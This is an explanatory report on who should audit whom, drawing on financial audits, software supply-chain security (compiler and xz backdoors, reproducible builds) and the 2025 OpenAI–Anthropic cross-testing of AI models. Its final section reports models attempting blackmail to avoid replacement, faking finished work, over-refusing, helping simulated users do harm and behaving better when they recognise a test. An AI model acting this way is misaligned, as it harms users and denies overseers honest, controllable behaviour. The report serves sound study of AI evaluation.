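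A fixed rule can also apply the wrong test or read incomplete data. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe records from Certisyn, a company that monitors public web pages for changes. Of 298 pages that changed, 294 stayed the same length, so a rule that compared lengths would have missed nearly all of them. Comparing hashes caught the changes, but for 74 addresses the company's software had stopped reading at its limit of about 8.4 million bytes. The hashes of those pages were correct but covered only the part before the limit.

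For the software module, fixed checks can confirm that the firm received the version the laboratory tested and that ten known attacks fail, but they can't detect an attack nobody has described. The firm still needs an AI or human reviewer for that, and it should choose one by planting known flaws in sample code and counting how many get past both the reviewer and the supplier's model. The firm needs to know which model the supplier uses for this test, so it should ask before signing the contract.

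## What does financial auditing show about who should choose and pay the auditor?

People who lend to a company or buy its shares have much the same problem as the firm buying the software module. They depend on records that the company keeps, and the company gains if those records look good. Auditors check the records, but the company usually pays them. Economists have measured how this affects the audit results and what changes when someone else pays.

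### How a company audit works

US securities law has required annual audits since the 1930s. The company prepares its accounts, and an outside accounting firm tests them, for example by tracing a sample of sales back to invoices and asking banks to confirm balances. The accounting firm then signs an opinion on whether the accounts are fair.

Until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the managers of American companies generally chose the auditor. A committee of the board now does so, but the company still pays. An auditor that exposes a fraud therefore risks losing a client. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found that half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the account within about a year, compared with 14–15% when the fraud came out some other way. Auditors exposed only about 16 of the frauds in the sample, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests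 that auditors were more likely to keep a client if they stayed silent.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The clearest test of auditor pay comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories had to hire a private firm to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. For those fees, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

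For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in year 1; 35,000 to 52,500 in year 2, depending on accuracy |
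| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles from their boilers. When the engineering colleges measured the same plants, they found that 59% did. The auditors also favoured numbers that wouldn't attract attention, with 73% of their readings just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

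Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from picking more honest firms.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The drop was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because accurate reports changed plants' behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases when emissions were over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% when they were only slightly over.

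Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The changes also depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, for instance, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors if it had gone on longer.

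The experiment is strong evidence against letting the audited party choose and pay its auditor. It provides little evidence about letting a rival do so, because the plants' neighbours, who had the most to gain from finding violations, neither chose nor paid the auditors.

### Credit ratings: who pays, and who gets to see the books

Credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, are a closer comparison because the investors who rely on them pay a few smaller agencies, such as Egan-Jones. Borrowers, or *issuers*, pay the large agencies for their own ratings.

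Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers in 1974, four years after its competitor Moody's did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Before S&P switched, Moody's gave higher ratings. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. The increase came only from bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

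The more recent *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) examined loans whose interest rate goes up when the borrower's rating goes down. On one Disney loan from 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but a further downgrade to A− would have cost it up to about $225,000 a year. Agencies were 26% less likely to downgrade a client in any given quarter when the downgrade would cost the client more (by one standard deviation), a difference an impartial agency would ignore. The pattern continued after S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over inflated ratings from before the 2008 financial crisis.

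The banks that made these loans charged extra to cover the bias they expected, and they were more likely to sell the loans it affected most. Later buyers, who tended to know less, adjusted for the bias less. A biased audit does the most harm to people who don't know how the auditor makes its money.

But higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reinterprets the 1974 result, finding that issuer-paid agencies became better and earlier predictors of default relative to investor-paid ones. One likely reason is their access to private information. HKUST's *When Credit Ratings Predict Fraud* (2025) points out that S&P gets better private information because the rated companies are its clients, and that agencies saw trouble at the Italian food company Parmalat that many stock analysts missed.

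Neither issuer-paid nor investor-paid credit ratings are better overall. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that ratings from S&P, which issuers pay, were stricter and more accurate than those from Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Ratings from Fitch, also paid by issuers, were more lenient than Egan-Jones's and no more accurate. Investors can bias a rating too, because an investor who already owns a bond wants it rated highly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which ratings leaned towards the client's position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors.

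Still, an investor-paid agency can improve disclosure without being more accurate. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* shows that managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones began rating their company, and that coverage by S&P had no such effect. Managers may see less point in hiding a problem that someone outside their control is likely to report.

A buyer's auditing agent is in much the same position as Egan-Jones. The supplier can't buy leniency from it, but has no particular reason to show it anything.

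### Who actually exposes fraud?

Some checkers make money only if they find something wrong. A *short seller* borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. If the price falls from $100 to $60, the short seller keeps $40 a share, minus costs. A short seller usually needs a flaw to become widely known so that the price falls, whereas a buyer who finds one might quietly settle for a discount.

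Dyck and colleagues traced who first brought 216 alleged frauds at large American companies to light between 1996 and 2004. In 152 cases it was someone outside the company's management and board:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Stock analysts | About 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
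| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers | 3% |

The short sellers' share is partly a guess, because they rarely identify themselves. The researchers credited them with a case when bets against the company were unusually high in the three months before the news broke. The figures also leave out fraud that auditors prevented or stopped early, so they understate what auditors contribute.

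Shareholders exposed very few frauds and lenders none, even though both had money at stake. Perhaps each could leave the work to the others, as the twenty buyers of the software module might. A direct reward worked better. People who report fraud against the US government can receive 15–30% of the money it recovers, and such cases are common in healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere. It also helped that employees already knew what was going on.

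Auditors began uncovering a larger share of fraud cases without any change in who paid them. Their share rose from 6% to 24% after a new standard in October 2002 gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The Enron and WorldCom scandals had also just frightened the profession, so the standard may not explain the whole increase.

### Wirecard

The German payments company Wirecard is the best-known recent case of hostile outsiders being right. Short sellers and the *Financial Times* questioned its accounts for years, while its auditor, EY, kept approving them. In early 2019 the newspaper reported suspected forgery in Wirecard's Singapore office. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, responded by banning new bets against the shares for two months. It then filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation.

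In June 2020, EY refused to sign Wirecard's latest accounts because it could not confirm that €1.9 billion in cash existed. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. The *Financial Times* reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. A purchasing agent makes the same mistake when it accepts the supplier's copy of a test report.

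The outsiders had a motive to keep investigating, but they couldn't demand bank statements. The company survived their accusations for years, then collapsed within days after its own auditor, which could ask the banks, refused to sign its accounts.

### When the accuser is lying

BaFin was wrong about Wirecard, but it had reason to worry, because a short seller can profit from a false accusation by buying the shares back before anyone disproves it. In *Short and Distort* (2020), the law professor Joshua Mitts examined 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on medium-sized and large companies. Share prices typically fell and then rebounded sharply, as one would expect if many of the attacks were misleading. An author whose pseudonym loses credibility can switch to a new one.

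American law prohibits false statements made to deceive investors. The European Union bans spreading misleading information about shares and requires people who publish investment recommendations to disclose their conflicts of interest. Investors must also disclose large short positions. These rules allow hostile claims, but they expose the accuser's stake and make lying risky. They work badly if the regulator goes after the accuser without checking the accusation, as happened with Wirecard.

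A marketplace could apply similar rules to auditing agents. An agent that accuses a supplier would have to identify its principal, say what the principal stands to gain, and attach evidence that others can check. The principal would be liable for any accusation it knew to be false.

Short sellers also depend on institutions that a software buyer may not have. Securities law makes public companies publish accounts, which outsiders can examine. Shareholders can sue over false accounts, so a well-founded accusation is expensive for the company. Regulators can demand records that short sellers can't see. Short sellers who turn out to be right also make money on the stock market. A private supplier publishes no test results, and its critics can't profit by shorting a software module.

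### What audit regulators say about AI

Financial auditors now use AI tools, and their regulators have begun to ask whether the tools work. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), reviewed the six largest firms in its *Thematic Review* (2025). All six had processes for approving automated tools before use, but only two explicitly recorded a tool's limitations in the approval documents. The firms were still working out how to monitor the tools' effect on audit quality. Scottish Financial News' *FRC: Major accounting firms using AI without quality oversight* adds that they had mostly tracked usage for licensing purposes, which does not show whether the tools improved their audits.

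In March 2026 the FRC published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). The announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. The guidance warns that a tool's output may be wrong, that staff may misuse a correct output, and that a firm's method may break auditing standards even if the tool works as intended.

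One of its examples would also apply to a security audit. An auditor asks an AI tool to assess a company's financial controls one by one and then combine the results, but doesn't tell it to look for weaknesses that several controls share. The tool's overall assessment may therefore be too favourable. In another example, a tool summarises only the parts of a contract that deal with leases, and the auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract.

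Under the guidance, accounting firms and the individuals in charge remain accountable for the quality of the audit even when they use AI tools, as the accountants' professional body ACCA notes in *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*. Better tools also don't remove the auditor's conflict of interest, because an auditor that depends on the client's fees can ignore an AI tool's warning as easily as a colleague's.

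### What this means for auditing agents

The supplier should not choose or pay the agent whose verdict other people rely on, although Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the audited party pays for most outside audits of algorithms today. A marketplace could borrow the Gujarat rules by charging a small fee on each sale, assigning a testing agent at random, paying it a fixed amount plus a bonus for accuracy, and secretly repeating some of its tests with a different model. Repeating a software test is much cheaper than sending engineers to a factory, so the marketplace could probably repeat far more than 20% of the tests. The buyer's own agent would still be useful for raising doubts that a neutral tester has little reason to pursue, as the short sellers did with Wirecard. But someone with access to the supplier's records has to investigate those doubts, and someone with authority over the supplier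 has to act on the findings.

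## What does software security show about checking suppliers one does not trust?

A software buyer that doesn't trust a supplier can check the program's *source code*, the version that people write and read, if it can get the code and use tools the supplier doesn't control. This is similar to an accountant asking the bank about a company's cash balance. Software companies have also spent years finding flaws in each other's products, so they have more practical experience of rival audits than almost anyone else.

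### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Before a computer can run most source code, a program called a *compiler* translates it into machine code, which people find very hard to read. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a compiler with two secret alterations. Whenever it translates the login program of the Unix operating system, it adds a password known only to the attacker. Whenever it translates a new version of the compiler, it adds both alterations to that version. The attacker could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source code, and they would survive because each compiler would add them to the next.

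Reading the source code of the login program and the compiler would not reveal Thompson's attack. Schneier's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006) recounts that Thompson tried it on an experimental victim. The victim never noticed, even after examining the machine code, because the compiler had also altered the tool for examining it to hide the attack.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) sets out a defence that uses a second, unrelated compiler, though many security specialists had believed there was no defence. Suppose the firm suspects compiler A, whose developer says it made A by compiling A's source code with A itself. The firm has A, its source code and the second compiler, T.

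1. The firm uses T to translate A's source code, which produces a new compiler, B. Its machine code differs from A's because T translates in its own way, but B should do the same job as an honest A.
2. The firm uses B to translate A's source code again, which produces C.
3. The firm compares C with A, byte by byte.

If A has not been tampered with, A and B implement the same source code and translate it identically, so C matches A. If A contains a backdoor that isn't in its source code, C won't contain it and the two won't match. The method works only if the compiler always gives the same output for the same input.

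T doesn't have to be trustworthy. Even if it contains a backdoor, it produces a false match only if it inserts the same backdoor as A. A competitor's compiler would therefore be a good choice for T, since two competitors are unlikely to have planted the same backdoor. Wheeler proved that the method works and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one with a deliberate backdoor.

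An untrusted second party can replace a trusted one here because there is an exact right answer, unlike when judging whether a module is secure.

### Rebuilding the supplier's program

A similar comparison works for ordinary programs. Most people install software that someone else compiled, and they can't tell whether it matches the published source code. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) defines a *reproducible build* in the standard way, as one where anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make a bit-for-bit identical copy. If several independent groups rebuild a program and all get the copy the supplier distributes, an attacker who had altered that copy would have had to corrupt all of them.

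Levsen works on Debian, a free operating system that volunteers assemble from tens of thousands of packages. Debian records which tools, and which versions of them, were used to build each package. An independent server then recreates that setup, rebuilds the package and compares the result with the official copy.

Two untampered builds of the same source code often differ for trivial reasons, most commonly because a tool writes the current time into the file. Only 24% of Debian's packages were reproducible when volunteers first tested them in 2013 (Nesbitt, 2026, *Reproducible builds in language package managers*). The volunteers needed more than ten years of small repairs to reach today's level, and other kinds of software are far behind.

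| Software | Rebuilt copies that match exactly |
|---|---|
| Debian's next release, packages for standard PCs (May 2026) | 97.2% |
| Debian's next release, packages that run on any processor (May 2026) | 98.3% |
| Android apps from the F-Droid store that matched when first published | 78% |
| Popular Python packages, with two different rebuilding tools | 15.4% and 19.1% |

The Debian figures are Levsen's. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, summarises the research behind the others. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of F-Droid apps and succeeded with 83%. Of those rebuilds, 94% matched the originals. Most rebuilds that failed did so because components the app needed were no longer available, so a buyer that may want to check a program later should keep copies of everything that went into it.

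Dietrich, Sun and colleagues found that many of the Python packages differed only in ways that didn't matter. When their software ignored those differences, 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds made from equivalent source code passed. This is a reasonable compromise, but an attacker might be able to hide malicious changes among the differences that the software ignores.

Since May 2026, Debian's software has kept a new package out of the next release if the package can't be reproduced (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). It does the same for existing packages that stop being reproducible, though the release team can grant exceptions. A marketplace could impose a similar rule on its sellers.

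A match shows only that a program corresponds to its source code, which may itself be unsafe. Rebuilding also won't expose Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler. The firm's biggest obstacle is that commercial suppliers usually keep their source code secret. The supplier might agree to show its code to the testing laboratory, which could rebuild the module and sign a hash of the result. The firm would then have to trust the laboratory, but only to run a build and report the result.

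### How browser makers removed Symantec

The closest case to a rival audit concerns website certificates. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks the site's certificate. The company that issued it, called a *certificate authority*, vouches that the site controls the bank's web address. Browsers accept certificates from every authority on their list, so one careless authority can put any website at risk. Symantec ran one of the largest authorities. Google made the Chrome browser and owned websites that a false certificate could help someone impersonate.

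In 2015, Symantec disclosed that it had issued 23 test certificates for web addresses without the knowledge of their owners, who included Google and the browser maker Opera. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more in a few minutes using only public certificate logs, which are hash-tree logs like the one proposed for the laboratory's reports. Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. Symantec also claimed that no test certificates had left its network, but according to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, one for www.google.com was in the public logs.

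Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates. In January 2017, a post on a public Mozilla mailing list pointed out more questionable certificates. An investigation then found that Symantec had let several outside organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security problems at those organisations, according to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Chrome stopped accepting certificates from Symantec's old systems in stages during 2018, which gave website owners time to replace them. Symantec sold its certificate business to another authority, DigiCert.

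Anyone could look up the certificates, so Google didn't need access to Symantec's offices or a court order, and others could check Google's claims. An authority must not issue a certificate for a web address without the owner's permission, and that rule was simple enough to leave little room for argument. Browser makers could enforce it themselves because a certificate is almost worthless if browsers reject it.

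Symantec objected strongly, saying in a statement quoted by CircleID (2017) that every major authority had issued bad certificates and that Google had singled it out. In a passage quoted by Bernoff, it also denied Google's claim that it had wrongly issued 30,000 certificates, putting the number at 127. Google seems to have counted every certificate that the poorly supervised partners had handled, while Symantec counted only those it had identified as faulty.

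Google had a conflict of interest. It set Chrome's rules, investigated Symantec and decided the penalty, and in January 2017 it had announced its own certificate authority, initially for its own services. It could easily have used security as an excuse to damage a competitor. But Mozilla kept its own public list of Symantec's failings, and the debate took place on open mailing lists where Symantec could reply. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the outcome as a consensus across browsers. Google also risked annoying its own users, who would see warnings on any website that hadn't replaced its certificate. These safeguards make the decision look fair. A marketplace that competed with its sellers and judged them on evidence only it could see would lack them.

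Exclusion also takes effect only when everyone updates their lists. In November 2026, public build machines run by the software-hosting company GitHub were still accepting certificates from compromised issuers of the authority eMudhra, as Nesbitt reports in *This Week in Package Management* (2026). Apple had not yet updated the list those machines used.

### Google's 90-day deadline

Google's Project Zero has even less formal authority. Since 2014, this team of security researchers has looked for flaws in other companies' products as well as Google's own. It reports each flaw privately and normally gives the developer 90 days to fix it, then publishes the details even if there is no fix. If the developer meets the deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing so users can install the fix.

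The team reported 376 flaws under the deadline between 2019 and 2021, and developers had fixed 351 of them, or 93%, according to figures it published in 2022. The average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days to 52 over roughly three years. About a quarter of the flaws were in Microsoft's products and 16% were in Google's own. The deadline probably helped, but there was no comparison group, and companies had other reasons to fix flaws faster.

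Publishing a flaw can also help attackers. In January 2015, Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that this put customers at risk. Google soon added a grace period of up to 14 days for fixes that were nearly ready.

A buyer's auditing agent could threaten to publish the flaws it finds, but the buyer might agree to keep them secret in exchange for a discount. Project Zero makes such a deal much harder by applying the same public disclosure deadline to every vendor. A group of buyers could commit to a similar deadline before their agents find anything.

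### Genuine signatures on malicious code

In 2020, attackers broke into SolarWinds, whose network-management software was popular with large companies and governments. They replaced a source file while the company's server was compiling the program, then restored the original, so developers saw nothing unusual. SolarWinds signed the infected program and sent it out as a routine update. Up to about 18,000 customers installed it, and it passed their computers' signature checks because the signature was genuine.

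Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, cites SolarWinds as evidence that reproducible builds have real benefits. A clean rebuild on a separate machine would have differed from the infected version, but customers couldn't compare the two because they didn't have the source code. The infected updates had been going out since March 2020. The security company FireEye, itself a customer, found the malicious code that December while investigating a break-in on its own network.

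The backdoor in xz, a file-compression tool used in most Linux systems, was harder to catch. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on the project, became one of its maintainers, and released two versions with a backdoor in early 2024. It could have let an attacker run commands on many servers. In March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, investigated why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and found the backdoor. It was still mostly in test versions of Linux, but it might have spread much further if it had not slowed logins.

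Rebuilding xz from the official release would have reproduced the backdoor. But a script that activated it was only in the packaged release, not in the public repository where people normally review changes, so comparing the two would have revealed the script. Honest releases complicate this comparison because they often contain extra files and unclear version labels. Reproducible Builds describes a tool from Li, Jiang and colleagues that matches Python packages to the exact point in the repository they came from. In their test of 2,984 packages, relying on version labels failed for about 15% and would have left more than 10.3 million changes to audit. Their tool reduced that to under 65,000.

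A careful check does not help if somebody replaces the file afterwards. Nesbitt describes a flaw in APT, the program that installs Debian's packages, that let an attacker on the network swap a package after APT had verified it. For the same reason, the firm should hash the copy of the module it runs as well as the copy it received.

### More flaws than maintainers can fix

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. On CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, language models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to its strongest models to find flaws in important software. The company also searches open-source programs and reports the flaws to their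 maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

By 2 November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. In May, the figures were 1,596 reported and 97 patched, as Coopersmith noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The share of reported flaws with a known patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

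The security company VulnCheck gave a harsher account. Its researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026), a German analysis, explains that the two counts of fixes differ because the 217 are entries with the status "fixed", whereas the 629 include every patch Anthropic knows maintainers have released.

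629 out of 5,087 is a fairer measure of maintainers' progress than 217 fixes out of all 37,966 possible flaws (0.57%), because maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. Neither count includes flaws that Glasswing's partners found and fixed in their own products.

VulnCheck's review is itself a small rival audit. Anthropic benefits if its models look powerful, and VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, benefits from attention to its criticism. Outsiders can check much of what both companies claim because the ledger is public. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it first publishes only a hash of each finding, so that attackers learn nothing useful. Once it publishes the details, anyone can check them against the hash. The dates come from Anthropic's own records, so the hash doesn't prove when the company found a flaw.

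In the ledger, "duplicate" means that an entry describes the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is therefore mistaken in presenting a jump in duplicates, from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first.

VulnCheck's criticism of the reports' quality is better supported. Anthropic advertises that 94.2% of findings were real, but this covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms had reviewed. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 of the reports they received. They rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to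 assess the other nine. This is only one project, but it shows that reports that take little effort to produce can create a lot of work for maintainers.

AI can write patches too, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom produced a complete fix. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, and simpler flaws are presumably easier to fix.

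If the firm's auditing agent sends the supplier 45 alleged flaws and most are wrong, the supplier has a good excuse to ignore the rest. The agent should therefore have to demonstrate each flaw on a copy of the module before reporting it. The firm has an advantage over Anthropic because it pays the supplier and can write a repair deadline into the contract. It should also withhold part of the payment until its own agent has tested the fix, since a supplier rushing to meet the deadline may ship the first patch its AI writes.

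## What happened when rival AI companies tested each other's models?

AI companies have much less practice than software companies at finding flaws in each other's products. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) calls this the first major exercise of its kind. The exercise is the closest real case so far to a rival audit of AI models, because the two companies compete for the same customers and AI agents did much of Anthropic's testing.

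### Who tested what

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through the public API. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interrupted the tests, but each still had only black-box access to the other's models.

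The findings from Anthropic's side come from a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

| What the test measured | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the developer's instructions when a user pushes against them | OpenAI | Claude models slightly better than o3 |
| Resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get forbidden answers | OpenAI | Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini |
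| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| Breaking promises, faking results and similar deceit under pressure | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did it least; almost no difference between the companies |
| Helping a simulated user do harm | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini much more willing than o3 or Claude models |
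| Agreeing with a simulated user's delusions | Anthropic | Most frequent in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 |
| Blackmail to avoid being replaced | Anthropic | Every model tried it in some scenarios |

The two companies' tests gave quite different impressions of o4-mini. OpenAI disguised each of 60 questions that its policies prohibit in about 20 ways, and o4-mini resisted most of these attempts. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, o4-mini often gave detailed help with requests about drugs or weapons, sometimes after little more than a direct request. Both results can be right because a model can be hard to trick and still too willing to help someone who asks directly.

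Each company also found that the other's models refused too much. OpenAI criticized Claude for refusing to answer factual questions, while Anthropic found that o3 wrongly refused about 4% of requests in extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. These tests measured different kinds of caution. On one set of factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so whether o3 did better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A firm buying software would probably prefer an auditing agent that admits when it doesn't know.

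### How an agent runs a test

OpenAI mostly used fixed tests. In one, researchers gave Claude sequences of prompts that people had already found to work against particular models. To test for deceit, they put each model through 13 scenarios 100 times. In one scenario, they gave the model an impossible programming task and checked whether it would falsely claim to have finished.

Anthropic had Claude-based agents do more of the testing. Some generated thousands of simulated conversations, and an investigator agent ran 50 open-ended investigations per model, each about 100 turns long. People built a third set of tests by hand.

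In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that lets anyone run audits of this kind. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes a large audit that Anthropic runs on models, with 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. Suppose one scenario asks whether a sales agent will lie about a failed security test. A session could go like this:

1. The investigator, an AI model, writes instructions that make the tested model a sales agent for a software supplier.
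2. It plays a customer who asks about security. When the sales agent opens the company's files, the investigator invents a report of a failed test.
3. If the sales agent answers honestly, the investigator rewinds the conversation and tries again with more pressure, such as a message from a manager about missed sales targets.
4. A separate judge model reads the conversation and scores it on about 30 kinds of behaviour, including honesty.

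An auditor that can rewind the conversation and invent files has a big advantage over a purchasing agent, which gets only one attempt at a live negotiation and can't invent the supplier's files. A buyer could run such an audit before the deal if the supplier provided a test copy of its sales agent, but the buyer would have to trust that the supplier used the same agent in real sales.

These agents miss some problem behaviours. In Anthropic's own trials, the agent it had built for broad searches found seven of ten odd behaviours that researchers had planted in models, and a person still had to review the many conversations it produced. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, and OpenAI reports that this awareness has already affected behavioural test results. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and measures to make the simulations more realistic.

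In the 2025 exercise, Claude also did much of the scoring, which could have favoured Claude models, since models used as judges tend to give higher scores to models that resemble them. Anthropic acknowledged this risk, and also noted that its test software didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practices and may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models. Even so, o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures.

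### Did rivalry make the tests tougher?

The reports contain few signs that either company was trying to embarrass the other. When OpenAI's researchers reviewed the jailbreak results by hand, they concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap by which Claude appeared to do worse than o3 and o4-mini. Claude often refused by politely redirecting the user, and the grading software wrongly counted this as compliance. OpenAI published the correction even though it helped a competitor, which a buyer's agent seeking a refund would have no reason to do.

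Consent probably also softened the exercise in less visible ways. Each company knew the other was writing a report about its models, which gave it a reason to be polite. Both also benefit if the public believes AI is reasonably safe, and the economic argument for relying on rivals is weaker when their interests overlap. They did publish the finding that every model would sometimes attempt blackmail, so they were willing to report some damaging results, but readers can't tell whether either company left anything out.

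The tests were also less hostile than they could have been. OpenAI used its existing tests with minimal changes and had developed almost all of the deceit scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. Such tests could easily miss weaknesses that only Claude has, which a determined rival would have spent months looking for.

OpenAI found the exchange useful. Some of Anthropic's scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, covered subjects outside OpenAI's usual tests, while Anthropic's main criticisms generally matched problems OpenAI was already working on. This suggests that the benefit came more from a second team's different ideas than from that team being a competitor. One exchange isn't enough to be sure, though. It would help if a neutral organisation, such as a government institute, tested the same models separately and compared its findings with the rivals'.

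### Testing without an invitation

Anthropic's list of its alignment research up to July 2026 includes no second exchange with OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that the two had been close to an agreement. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a broader plan for a safety standards body without government oversight, which the three companies hope to launch by early 2027.

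Anthropic has continued to test its competitors' models. Anthropic (2026) describes simulations with 14 models from six companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The models' misconduct included sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Google and OpenAI could test Claude in the same way, and outsiders can too. The UK's AI Security Institute has already used Petri in its research.

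A company can test a rival's released model without a formal exchange, which gives the rival less chance to negotiate what the tester looks for. But the tester gets less access, because only the model's developer can relax the outer safeguards or provide an unreleased version. The developer can also cut the tester off. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) notes that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute over its terms of use, which both companies called unrelated to the tests.

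### What a non-competitor saw

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw much more of Anthropic's internal work than OpenAI had. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff that worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

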